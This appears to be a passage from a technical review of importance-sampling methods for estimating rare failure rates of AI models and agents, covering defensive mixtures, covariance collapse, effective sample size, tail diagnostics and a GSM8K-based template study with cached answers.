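A defensive mixture removes the bias and caps the weights, but it finds a missed failure region more slowly than direct sampling does. Its draws from p hit a region B of probability ρ at λ times the direct-sampling rate, so the evaluator needs about 3/(λρ) draws for a 95% chance of hitting B at least once. With ρ = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is 300,000 draws, compared with 30,000 for direct sampling. Hesterberg's claim that the mixture prevents accidental underrepresentation of parts of the sample space holds for parts that p samples often, but not for rare failure regions.

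*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) tests a defensive mixture, both during learning and in the final estimate, on a problem with two separate failure regions and a true rate of 4.79 × 10⁻⁶. With λ = 0.1 and 100,000 draws per run, the estimates varied by 7.5% from run to run, and raising λ to 0.5 increased this to 9.8%. A version without the mixture, which instead kept the fitted distributions from becoming too narrow, varied by only 1.8%. The defensive share could hardly have helped here, because at λ = 0.1 it amounts to 10,000 draws from p, which would hit a failure in about one run in twenty. The estimates were close to the true rate because the learned part of the proposal had already found both regions.

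### How learning makes a missed region harder to find

If one round misses a failure region, the cross-entropy method can make later rounds more likely to miss it too. Suppose the 10,000-draw pilot finds region A but not region B, and is the first of many learning rounds of the same size, with Kim and colleagues' smoothing of ζ = 0.1. The update multiplies the probability of value 2 by 0.9 in each of the first four tables, so B's probability falls to 0.9⁴, or 66%, of what it was, while A becomes 13 times as likely. The next round will almost certainly find A again and reduce B's probability further.

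The expected numbers of hits in B over the following rounds are 0.66, 0.43, 0.28 and so on. They add up to only 1.9 over infinitely many rounds, so B has about a 15% chance of never turning up. Nine more rounds of direct sampling would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing it. With faster learning (ζ = 0.5), each update based only on hits in A divides B's probability by 16, and the chance that B never turns up in a later round rises to 94%.

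If a later round produces a sample in B, that sample will get a large weight. In the second round, it would weigh about one and a half times as much as all the failures in A combined, and the next proposal would shift towards B. This correction requires at least one sample in B, and each round without one makes a hit in the next round less likely.

After ten learning rounds that find failures only in A, the smoothed proposal gives B about 1.5% of its original probability. The estimator is still unbiased, but 98.5% of final runs with 10,000 draws would miss B, and a single hit would add about 6.8 × 10⁻³ to the estimate, or 34 times the true rate. Adding a 10% defensive mixture reduces the share of runs that miss B to 89% and the amount a hit adds to about 9 × 10⁻⁴. Kim and colleagues add the mixture only after the last learning round, so the proposal can't be updated if the mixture reveals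 a new failure region.

Running a search from many starting points can still miss a region, because all the starting points may lead to the same places. Lorek and colleagues built a function of two variables with three peaks and ran an uphill search from 1,000 random starting points. The search ended at the first peak 499 times and at the second 501 times. It never reached the third, because near the centre, where most searches began, going uphill led towards one of the first two. Their method, which fits a mixture of normal distributions to the highest-scoring draws and gradually raises the threshold, placed at least one component at each peak, though they caution that it can also miss regions.

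When failures form separate clusters, importance sampling can miss the less likely ones and give a biased estimate, according to *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025). An evaluator would see this bias in a typical run, but the estimator is biased in the strict sense only if the proposal cannot reach the missing cluster. Kruse and colleagues also show that a proposal stretched over two clusters wastes many of its draws on the empty space between them. Their remedy is to learn a reversible transformation that maps the simulator's outcomes to a simple bell-shaped distribution, where a search can move between clusters more easily. They first have to learn the transformation from ordinary simulations, and they used between 100,000 and 500,000 of them for a simulated robot and a racing car.

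### Collapse in high dimension

Many simulators use continuous variables for test conditions, such as wind speed or sensor noise. Evaluators often fit a normal distribution to the failing conditions, with a covariance matrix that describes each variable's spread and how the variables vary together. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so it never breaks the support condition. But it can become so narrow that it almost never samples some failure regions, which has nearly the same effect as breaking the condition.

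Lorek and colleagues illustrate this with a standard normal variable that counts as a failure when it exceeds 4. The closest normal distribution by KL divergence has the same mean and variance as the failures themselves, about 4.23 and 0.047. The variance of the resulting estimate depends on the integral of p²/q over the failures. For a proposal with mean m and variance σ², that integrand is proportional to

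exp(−x² + (x − m)²/(2σ²))

If σ² is below 1/2, the second term eventually outgrows the first and the integral is infinite. The fitted variance of 0.047 is well below 1/2, so the estimator has infinite variance even when the cross-entropy fit is carried out perfectly. A draw near 4.2 has a weight of about 0.00003, while a draw at 6 would have a weight of about 1.5 million.

This does little harm with a single variable. The proposal will almost never draw a value above 6, but such values make up only about 0.003% of the failures. The harm grows with the number of variables because their errors multiply. If the proposal's standard deviation is 20% too small for a variable that has no effect on failure, the expected squared weight grows by a factor of 1.21. Two such variables multiply it by about 1.5, 40 by about 2,000, and 100 by about 180 million.

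Errors of this kind are hard to avoid, since a covariance matrix for 100 variables has 5,050 separate entries to estimate. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2026), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, worked out how many draws that takes. They study the quantity

M = (d/n) · L

where d is the number of variables, n is the number of draws, and L is the largest weight among the failing draws, scaled so that the average over all draws is one. As d grows, the relative error of the estimated matrix goes to zero if M does, and to infinity if M does. It is therefore not enough for the number of draws to grow in proportion to the number of variables, because the largest weight grows too.

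The largest weight depends on how narrow the current proposal is. Let λ₁ be the proposal's smallest variance in any direction, with the target's variance equal to 1. The estimate becomes accurate if the sample size n grows faster than d^(1/λ₁), where d is the number of variables. Slower growth is not enough when the proposal is narrow in directions unrelated to failure, and Beh and colleagues found the same threshold in some cases where the directions were relevant. The threshold grows as d² if λ₁ is 0.5 and as d⁴ if it is 0.25. For 100 variables, those powers are 10,000 and 100 million, though the theorem gives rates of growth, not exact sample sizes.

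The cross-entropy method can therefore make its own proposal worse. Fitting the failures closely makes the proposal narrow, and a narrow proposal produces some very large weights. These weights make the next covariance estimate noisy, which in turn makes the next proposal noisy. The theorem does not cover the whole process because it assumes that the probability of the event stays above a fixed level as the number of variables grows, so Beh and colleagues also ran experiments with much rarer events.

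Of the three experiments, one had 100 variables and a failure rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with 10,000 draws in each learning round. The other two had 334 variables and failure rates of a few in a million, with 5,000 draws per round. The standard cross-entropy method did not converge on the two larger problems, and on the smaller one most of its 200 repetitions had diverged after the third round. One variant adjusted the variance only in the direction where each round's new estimate of the failures' covariance was narrowest. It sometimes converged, but its errors were close to 100%, as they would be if its estimates were near zero. Another variant adjusted the variance only along the direction of the average failure and gave satisfactory results on two of the three problems. It also kept the largest minimum variance, as the theory would suggest.

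Lorek and colleagues prevent the collapse by requiring every component of a normal mixture to have at least half the target's variance in every direction. They prove that the estimate has finite variance whenever the components are strictly above this floor. Before fitting the mixture, they run a separate search stage that spreads components over the high-scoring regions without using weights. Without the floor, this search stage returned zero or an invalid number in all 20 runs on each of four of their seven main test problems, and in 19 of 20 on a fifth. With the floor, no run failed this way.

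They also compared their constrained method with Safe-ICE, an existing cross-entropy method designed to be safer than the standard one. On a two-variable problem with a true rate of 2.226 × 10⁻³, Safe-ICE gave 2.18 × 10⁻³. They then used the Powell function, a common optimization test function, and counted a failure when its value crossed a threshold. With four variables, Safe-ICE gave 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ against a reference value of 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. With 40 variables and the same reference value, Safe-ICE gave 9.14 × 10⁻²⁴, too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁸, while the constrained method gave 3.40 × 10⁻⁵.

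A positive number that small means Safe-ICE drew failures, but only ones that the target distribution would almost never produce. Lorek and colleagues think the proposal collapsed onto a small part of the failure region, but they do not trace the run to confirm this. The comparison covers only three problems because the public Safe-ICE code was slow, so it does not show how often the method breaks down.

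The theorem guarantees that the estimator has finite variance and is correct on average, but its estimates can still be far from the true rate. Lorek and colleagues applied the floor to an ordinary cross-entropy fit, without their search stage, on a problem with 100 variables and a single failure region. The true rate was 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. Twenty runs of 100,000 draws each, all from the same fitted proposal, gave estimates from 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. The average over all two million draws was 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the true rate.

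## Weight concentration and effective sample size

Lorek and colleagues could tell that their estimates were unreliable because they made 20 runs and knew the true rate. An evaluator with only one run and no known rate has to judge the estimate from the weights of its draws. The usual warning sign is weight concentration, in which a few draws account for most of the total weight, so the estimate depends on whether those draws happened to be sampled. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses this concentration as a number of draws.

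### The formula and its limits

Suppose N independent results y₁, …, y_N all have variance σ², and an evaluator averages them using fixed weights. The weighted average Σwy/Σw has variance

σ² · Σw²/(Σw)²

A plain average of n results has variance σ²/n. The two variances are equal when

n = (Σw)²/Σw²

and this n is the ESS. Four draws with equal weights have an ESS of 4. If three of them have weight 1 and the other has weight 7, the ESS is 10²/52, or 1.9. As *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) points out, the ESS always lies between 1 and N.

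The derivation assumes that the weights are fixed and unrelated to the results. Neither assumption holds in importance sampling, because a draw's weight and its result both depend on which case came up. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) defines the true ESS through a ratio of variances, so it is the number of direct draws that would be as precise as the weighted sample. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) reexamined the derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and found so many approximations that they doubt the formula is even a reasonable approximation of the true ESS.

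For the booking agent that fails on some leap-day requests, 10,000 weighted draws gave an estimate as precise as about nine million direct runs would, so the true ESS is about nine million. The formula gives only about 1,000, because nearly all the weight belongs to the 1,000 or so ordinary requests, each with a weight of about 10. The formula's value cannot exceed N, which is 10,000 here, so it could not have given the right answer.

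The agent handles those ordinary requests correctly, and a successful run adds f · w = 0 to the estimate, whatever its weight. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) relays the same objection from the statistician Art Owen: how well importance sampling works depends on the quantity being averaged, and the usual ESS ignores it. Owen's version multiplies each weight by the size of the result before applying the formula. When failures count as 1 and successes as 0, only the failures remain, and the result is the in-event ESS:

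in-event ESS = (Σ f · w)² / (Σ f · w²)

The booking agent's 90 failures have equal weights, so the in-event effective sample size (ESS) is 90. Nine million direct runs would also produce 90 failures on average.

The in-event ESS is the version that bears on a failure rate, because it determines the standard error that the evaluator reports. If the sample variance uses N as its divisor, then

estimated relative standard error = √(1/(in-event ESS) − 1/N)

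For the booking agent, this is √(1/90 − 1/10,000), or 10.5%. The in-event ESS and the confidence interval are computed from the same two sums, so a high in-event ESS is not extra evidence that a narrow interval is accurate. The ESS over all draws matters more if an analyst divides by the total weight instead of N, because the weights of successful runs then affect the estimate too.

### Scarce failures and uneven weights

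The in-event ESS can be low because there are few failures or because their weights are very unequal. Yang and colleagues split the estimator's variance along these lines. Let r be the probability that a draw from q fails, and let q_E be the distribution of those failing draws, which is q restricted to failures and rescaled. The ideal proposal q⋆ is the same thing for p. The chi-square divergence measures how far apart the two are:

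χ² = Σ q⋆(x)²/q_E(x) − 1

The sum runs over the failing cases, and χ² is zero when q_E and q⋆ are identical. On a failing case, p = μ · q⋆ and q = r · q_E, so the weight is

w = (μ/r) · q⋆/q_E

The average of f · w² under q is then

r · (μ/r)² · Σ q⋆²/q_E = (μ²/r) · (1 + χ²)

Subtracting μ² gives the variance of a single draw's contribution, and dividing by N gives

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

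The term (1 − r)/r measures how scarce failures are under the proposal, and it is zero when every draw fails. The term χ²/r measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures, and it is zero when their relative proportions are the same as under p. Direct sampling has r = μ and χ² = 0, so all of its variance comes from the scarcity of failures.

A proposal that makes failures more common can still increase the variance. Once half of the draws fail, the scarcity term is 1, so raising r further can lower it by at most 1. The dispersion term has no upper limit, so a proposal that raises r by giving some failures too little probability can add far more to the dispersion term than it removes from the scarcity term.

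Dividing the in-event ESS by the number of failing draws estimates 1/(1 + χ²), which helps show why the ESS is low. If a run has 20 failures and an in-event ESS of 19, the weights are nearly equal and the evaluator mainly needs more draws. If a run has 9,000 failures and an in-event ESS of 1.2, the proposal is badly matched to the failures.

### A high score for a wrong estimate

In the earlier example with two failure regions, A and B were equally likely under p, but the search had found only A. The evaluator used a 10% defensive mixture and 10,000 final draws. The scarcity term for this proposal is 0.11 and the dispersion term is about 25,000, almost all of it due to B. An evaluator who has not found B would estimate a much smaller dispersion term.

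| | No hit in B (90% of runs) | One hit in B (9% of runs) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Relative standard error | 0.33% | 91% | 158% |
| In-event ESS | 9,000 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| χ² among failures | 0 | 7,400 | 22,500 |
| ESS over all draws | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When no draw hits B, the failures all have equal weights, so the in-event ESS is at its maximum, but the 95% confidence interval excludes the true rate. A single hit in B has a weight of 10, against a combined weight of 1 for the 9,000 failures in A, so it supplies 91% of the estimate and the in-event ESS falls to 11²/100, or 1.2. This estimate is too high, but its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 3.1 × 10⁻³, which contains the true rate.

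An evaluator who repeats the run until the in-event ESS looks adequate will therefore almost always report 10⁻⁴. Even the run that hits B gives too high an in-event ESS. The true value, calculated from N, r and χ², is 0.4, but the in-event ESS of any sample containing failures is at least 1.

The ESS over all draws is about 1,000 in both cases because the 1,000 or so draws from p carry nearly all the total weight. Each has a weight of 10, whether it passes or hits B, so a hit doesn't visibly change the ESS. When the learned part of the proposal covers only a tiny part of p, a defensive mixture gives an all-draw ESS close to λN. With λ = 0.5 it would be 5,000, and the evaluator would still learn nothing about the failures from it.

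### Weights that never appear

The ESS can stay high even when q badly under-covers a failure, because it is computed only from the cases that the evaluator drew. Such a failure has a large weight because q rarely produces it, so the weights that would lower the ESS most are also the most likely to be missing from the sample. In the two-region example, B accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum that defines χ², but nine in ten runs include no case from B.

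Yang and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a small artificial example where they know the true divergence. Their proposal distribution puts most of its probability on one side of the failure region and little on the other. Most batches include no draws from that second side, so most estimates of χ² fall far below the true value. Yang and colleagues add that undrawn failures can make the true χ² arbitrarily large while the observed ESS stays high.

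In the same example, they also estimate the KL divergence from q_E to q⋆, which averages ln(q_E/q⋆) over the proposal's own failures. Those estimates cluster close to the true value because failures that the proposal rarely samples contribute so little to this divergence. In the two-region example it is about ln 2, or 0.69, and it would hardly change if B became a thousand times less likely under q. Calculating it also requires μ. An evaluator who substitutes the estimate of 10⁻⁴ from a run that missed B will get a divergence of zero. Yang and colleagues use a related penalty to stop their proposal from narrowing too much during training, which is different from checking the finished estimate.

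The same thing has happened with a real language model. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated how often versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code. Their proposals partly or wholly reverse the effect of security training, and can push the model further towards insecure code. A single setting controls the size of this shift. To test its effect, the researchers varied the setting above and below its chosen value and drew 1,024 outputs at each value, for 35 failure rates they had also measured by counting failures directly.

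At the chosen value and at two units above it, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. At three units above, the median estimate was still off by a factor of only 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single output sequence had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at the previous position, so removing it would have lowered the estimate about 110-fold. That sequence did not appear in the new batch. The experiment used one random seed, so it does not show how often such a miss occurs.

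The earlier batch may not have looked suspicious either. If the dominant sequence came up once, the in-event ESS was about 1.02, which is a clear warning. But if the model wrote the same short piece of code 50 times, each copy counted as a separate draw and the in-event ESS was about 50. Adding up the weights of identical outputs would show that one sequence accounted for most of the estimate. The estimate may still be accurate, since one sequence can account for most failures, but the evaluator would know which output the next batch must include.

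Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed draws, also cannot account for failures missing from the sample. In a test on longer pieces of code, one of Reichherzer and colleagues' importance-sampling estimates was only 1.3% of the directly counted rate, with a bootstrap interval of 0.8% to 2.0% of that rate. None of the failing programs found by direct sampling appeared among the failures in the importance sample, so resampling could not add them.

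### The largest weight's share

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, make a more general case against judging an estimate by its own estimated variance. They prove that, for any small tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below the tolerance, whatever p and q are. Hard problems need far more draws than easy ones, so a low estimated variance at that sample size does not show that the estimate is accurate. The objection is theoretical, because the guaranteed sample size could be as large as 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect, but have not proved, that rescaled versions of the variance, which include the in-event ESS, have the same flaw.

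They also give an example at an ordinary scale, in which each draw is 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity being averaged equals 1 on every draw, so the correct answer is 1. A sample of 1,000 draws usually contains none with more than 66 heads, but the biased coin exceeds 66 heads about 78% of the time. The estimate therefore usually falls far below 1, and the estimated error is small because the draws with the largest weights are missing from the sample. Their plot shows the estimated error staying fairly small up to a million draws, which is misleading about the actual error.

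They suggest instead measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated batches, and accepting a sample size once this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. For a failure rate, the evaluator should compute the share from the failing draws only. If the largest share is s, the ESS is between 1/s and 1/s², so the two measures usually agree about extreme cases. A share of 91% puts the ESS between 1.1 and 1.2, and a share of 1% means it is at least 100.

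A large share means the estimate depends on one draw, such as the single hit in B. It doesn't always mean the proposal is bad, because with only three failures the largest share is at least a third, even if the weights are equal.

A sample can be too small even when its largest weight is a small share of the total, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show with a counterexample. Suppose q is uniform over a million cases, while p gives half its probability to one case and spreads the rest evenly. With 1,000 draws, 99.9% of batches miss that one case. In those batches, every weight is about 1/2, so the largest share is 0.1% and the estimate of the total probability is about 0.5 instead of 1. Averaging the largest share over many batches gives only about 0.2%, which still passes the test.

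Averaging works better in the two-region example, where the mean share is about 8%, which fails the test. But the evaluator sees this only after repeating the run until some batch hits B. That hit already reveals the second failure region, so the average adds little.

### The shape of the tail

The largest weight is noisy. A more stable way to judge whether much larger weights are likely is to look at how quickly the largest few hundred thin out as their size increases. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights. With 10,000 draws, it uses the largest 300. The fit gives a shape parameter k̂, and larger values mean a heavier tail.

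The weights have a finite variance if the true shape k is below 1/2, and they have no finite mean if k is 1 or more. Vehtari and colleagues found that estimates were very stable when k̂ was below 1/3. With their smoothing method, which replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, estimates remained useful up to a k̂ of about 0.7. Above that, convergence was impractically slow and the error estimates were unreliable, so they recommend that software warn users. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) uses k̂ to check approximations in Bayesian statistics.

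Vehtari and colleagues recommend a second fit that accounts for the quantity of interest, h. When h can be zero, they multiply each weight by √(1 + h²). If h is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, this multiplies the weights of failing runs by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged, so heavy weights on successful runs can still dominate the fit. An evaluator estimating a failure rate would do better to fit only the weights of failing runs.

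A high k̂ shows that the observed weights are spread too widely for the standard error to be trusted, but the estimate may still be close to the true rate. In the earlier example, where a normal variable counts as a failure above 4, the best-fitting normal proposal had a variance of 0.047. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) derives which moments of the weights are finite for proposals of this kind. The result implies a tail shape of 1 minus the variance, or 0.95 here, which approaches 1 as the threshold rises and failures become rarer. The paper also proves that the estimate converges on the true rate as the number of draws grows, however slowly that number grows and however rare the failures become. Beh, Flayac and colleagues conjecture that, once there are enough draws for both methods to work, the remaining error may shrink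 more slowly than it would under direct sampling.

A low k̂ is weaker evidence, because the fit extrapolates from observed weights. It can account for heavier weights of the same kind, such as those further out in the tail of a proposal that is slightly too narrow, but not for a separate failure region. When the two-region run misses B, the largest weights among the failures are all identical, so there is no tail to fit. Even the true distribution of weights has no heavy tail in that example, because the defensive mixture keeps every weight at or below 10. The weights therefore have finite variance, but the relative standard error is still 158%.

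Reducing large weights makes an estimate more stable but can also remove the evidence of a missed region. Vehtari and colleagues compare their own rule with one that caps each weight at √S times the average weight, where S is the number of draws, and note that this cap biases the largest weights downward. In the run with one hit in B, applying the cap to the failing draws would reduce the weight of the draw in B from 10 to about 0.12. The estimate would fall to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, close to what the evaluator would have reported without finding B.

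### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also find that accurately estimating a rare event's probability takes roughly e^D draws, where D is the KL divergence from q⋆ to q. The same D sets a lower limit on the relative standard error, but their result concerns the estimate's typical accuracy, which the variance can be a poor measure of. For direct sampling, the formula gives 1/μ draws, or 100,000 for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

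The answer is only approximate because D is the average of ln(q⋆/q) over the failures in deployment, and individual failures vary around that average. The estimate is probably accurate if the natural log of the number of draws exceeds D by more than this variation, and probably well below the true rate if it falls short of D by a similar amount. The theorem is most informative when the variation is small compared with D.

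When q misses a failure region, ln(q⋆/q) varies widely across failures, and e^D alone can badly underestimate the number of draws needed. In the two-region example, ln(q⋆/q) is −0.6 for every failure in A and 10.8 for every failure in B. The average is D = 5.1, so e^D is about 170 draws. At that sample size, 99.8% of runs would miss B. The theorem does not guarantee that 170 draws are enough, because the values differ from their average by 5.7 and the required number could be higher by a factor of about 300 (e^5.7).

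Beh, Flayac and colleagues replace the average with an exact condition. They consider a series of problems in which the failure rate, the proposal and the number of draws can all change. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate converges to 1 if and only if

q⋆(x)/(N · q(x)) = w(x)/(N · μ)

converges to zero in probability for failures x drawn from the target distribution. This quantity is the amount that one draw of x would add to the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate. The number of draws is therefore large enough when no typical failure in deployment would noticeably change the estimate by turning up once.

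Half of the failures in deployment belong to region B, where q⋆/q is 50,000. With 10,000 draws, a single hit there adds five times the true failure rate to the estimate. Reducing each hit's contribution to a tenth of the true rate would take 500,000 draws, of which about five on average would land in B. Beh, Flayac and colleagues prove that the expected number of failing draws can grow without limit while the estimate remains inaccurate. A proposal that rarely produces failures needs more draws, but the 9,000 failures in region A don't show that 10,000 draws are enough.

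Both results depend on q⋆, so an evaluator who doesn't know the true failures must estimate D from the sample. An estimate that is large relative to ln N is a reason to distrust the result, but a small one gives little reassurance. As Chatterjee and Diaconis warn, a diagnostic that is itself an importance-sampling estimate can fail for the same reasons as the estimate it checks. In a run that misses B, every failure has a weight 1.11 times the estimated failure rate, so the estimated D is ln 1.11 and the formula gives a required sample size of only one or two draws.

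## Testing the estimator where the true rate is known

Weights, tail fits and effective sample sizes describe only the failures that an evaluator has drawn. To check whether an estimator misses failures, the evaluator can test it on a problem with a reference probability, which is a precise value of μ from another source.

### Running every case

If a test space has M equally likely cases and the agent's outcome on each case never varies, the evaluator can find the true failure rate by running every case and dividing the number of failures by M. This enumeration uses no proposal, so it cannot miss a failure region. In the earlier template with two failure regions, running all million scenarios would produce 200 failures, including the 100 in region B that the search missed.

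Enumeration can also require fewer runs than direct sampling, which would need 50 million runs here, or 50 per scenario in the template, to reach a relative standard error of 1%.

When outputs are random, a single pass is no longer exact, because the rate is then the average of r(x), the probability of failing on case x. With m runs of every case, the relative standard error is

√(Σ r(x)(1 − r(x))/m) / Σ r(x)

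This error is at most 1/√(mMμ), roughly the error of direct sampling with the same number of runs. It is zero if every case either always fails or always passes.

The result is exact only for the listed cases. A template of 100,000 questions also gives only a coarse measurement, because a single question that always fails produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

### Nine arithmetic templates

Kim and colleagues built test spaces of this kind from nine word problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. They turned each problem into a template like the remora one, and report about 100,000 possible questions per template. Their value lists produce between 80,000 and 108,000 questions for eight of the templates, and 230,640 for the ninth, which is about juggling.

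They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For every question they generated and stored 16 answers from Qwen, 40 from gpt-oss and 32 from Gemini, or roughly 80 million answers across nine templates of 100,000 questions each. A simulated run picks a question, draws K of its stored answers with replacement, and takes a majority vote. K ranged from 4 to 24. Storing the answers let them repeat whole experiments hundreds of times without calling the models again.

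The failures clustered around particular values in the problems. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the ratio had a 1 for the cups of water, which often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason. In the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of 35 hectares or square yards.

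Estimated failure rates ranged from 0.017% to 12.5%, so some tasks were not close to saturated. On the remora template with votes of 16 answers, the rates were 0.061% for Qwen, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.025% for gpt-oss. All three would score above 99.9% on an ordinary benchmark, but the 99% interval for Qwen is well above the other two.

### Why savings ranged from none to 156-fold

Kim and colleagues define the saving as the number of votes direct sampling needs divided by the number importance sampling needs for an interval of the same width. It ranged from 0.95, slightly worse than direct sampling, to 156. With a 10% defensive mixture, the median saving over 52 combinations of model, template and K was about 2.8. The saving exceeded 10 in six combinations, and only the 156-fold case exceeded 20.

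That case was Gemini on the harvest template with votes of 16 answers. The template has 9 possible field sizes and 60 possible yields per unit of area. Kim and colleagues measure concentration by total variation distance, the share of failures that would have to move to other values to make every value equally common. For the yield, the distance was at least 0.97, out of a maximum of 0.983 for a factor with 60 values. So nearly every failure was a question that required multiplying 35 by 43. Only 150 of the template's 81,000 questions (0.19%) require this multiplication. Ten rounds of smoothed learning can raise their share of the draws to about 45%.

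With votes of 8 answers, the saving on the same template was only 2.75, because about a quarter of the failures had some other yield. If these scattered failures make up a share s of all failures, and the proposal draws them no more often than direct sampling would, their weights are at least 1 and they alone contribute at least about sμ to the variance of each draw. Direct sampling has a variance of about μ, so the saving cannot exceed 1/s, or about 4 here. With votes of 4 answers, the failure rate was nine times as high as with 16, the 150 questions could account for at most 21% of it, and the saving fell to 1.06.

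Savings usually grew with K because larger votes remove many of the occasional errors and leave the consistent ones. An agent that gets one attempt at each task has no vote to remove its occasional errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse for such agents, and also when a weak model fails in many different ways.

Concentrated failures don't guarantee a large saving either. On the remora template, gpt-oss's failures had a distance of 0.93 for one factor, but the saving with votes of 24 was 3.6-fold. Importance sampling used about a million votes to reach the reported precision, and direct sampling would have used 3.8 million. Rare failures take many draws to find in the first place, and those draws count towards the total.

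The rule for counting draws is generous to the method. Kim and colleagues count the learning draws towards the final sample, so their total includes only the larger of the two sets. An evaluator who takes a fresh final sample has to count both, which could halve any of the savings, leaving a factor of 78 in the best case and about 1.4 at the median.

Complete enumeration is also an option in spaces this small. In the 156-fold case, importance sampling used roughly 650,000 votes to reach a relative standard error of 0.32%. One vote on each of the 81,000 questions would have given a relative standard error of at most 11%, and would have revealed the 35 × 43 problem. Importance sampling is needed for spaces too large to enumerate, which the study doesn't test. The largest learning rounds had 100,000 draws, so the first of them on the remora template would reach about two thirds of all the questions,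 leaving little chance of missing a failure region.

### The interval check

To test whether the estimator's 99% intervals contain the true rate as often as they should, Kim and colleagues drew 100 independent sample sets at each sample size, calculated an interval from each, and counted how many contained a reference rate. The reference came from a billion simulated direct runs on the cache. Even at the lowest failure rate, a billion runs include about 170,000 failures, so the reference has a relative standard error of only 0.24%. They accepted a setting if its coverage was within one percentage point of 99%, meaning that at most two of the 100 intervals missed the reference rate.

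Each miss moves the measured coverage by a full percentage point, so the check is coarse. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a setting passes:

| True interval coverage | Probability of at most two misses in 100 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 98% | 68% |
| 97% | 42% |
| 95% | 12% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

The check reliably rejects intervals that miss the true rate one time in ten, but it often accepts intervals that miss three times as often as they should. Kim and colleagues tried many settings for each combination, varying the size of the learning rounds and the number of final draws (from 1,000 to a million), and reported the narrowest intervals among those that passed. If ten independent settings each had a true coverage of 95%, at least one would pass about 72% of the time.

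The reported savings cover only settings that passed the check against the reference rate. This restriction makes sense for comparing methods, since an interval can be narrow simply because it is wrong. But someone estimating an unknown rate has no reference rate and can't run the check. The 156-fold saving is therefore what an evaluator could achieve if they already knew which settings to trust. To judge the method's risk, a user would also need to know how many settings failed and how badly.

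Other work suggests that some importance-sampling intervals will contain the true rate less often than they should. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) includes an experiment in which 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time. *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling* (2010) corrects the p-values behind such intervals. In simulations, the corrected intervals kept at least their nominal coverage, while uncorrected ones could fall far short when there were few draws. For direct sampling, Kim and colleagues used the exact binomial interval, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) describes as conservative but safe. It is a little wider than necessary, which slightly favours importance sampling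 in the comparison when failures are few.

A coverage test should also repeat the search that learns the proposal. A hundred final samples from one learned proposal show only whether that proposal works. If one search in five misses a failure region, the evaluator will find this out only by running the search many times.

### What the cached answers leave out

The reference is nearly exact for the stored answers, but it can differ from the rate that fresh answers would give. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 20% of the time and is otherwise right. A vote of 16 fresh answers, with ties counting as failures, fails 0.7% of the time. Suppose the evaluator instead stores 16 answers and draws the answers for every vote from that set. Some sets will contain six or seven wrong answers by chance, and votes drawn from them will fail often. Averaged over all possible sets,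 the failure rate is 4.2%, six times the true rate.

The opposite happens for a question that the model usually gets wrong, because some caches contain too many right answers. When most questions are easy, the first effect could be larger, which may make the study's rates too high. The interval check cannot detect this, because the learning draws, the final draws and the reference all use the same cache. The comparison between sampling methods is less affected, since both methods use the same stored answers.

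### What "five nines" rests on

The title of Kim and colleagues' paper refers to 99.999% accuracy, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but their lowest estimate from observed failures was 17 times that. The only figure below 10⁻⁵ is an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ for combinations with no failures. For example, on a template about placing objects on trays, Qwen had a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ when each vote used 4 answers and no failures when it used 8 or 16.

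The bound is 5.3/n, the 99% confidence bound when n runs produce no failures, with n equal to a million. But the tray template has only 108,000 questions, and the million runs are votes resampled from its cache. Resampling the same answers a billion times would lower the formula's result to 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ without adding any evidence about the model.

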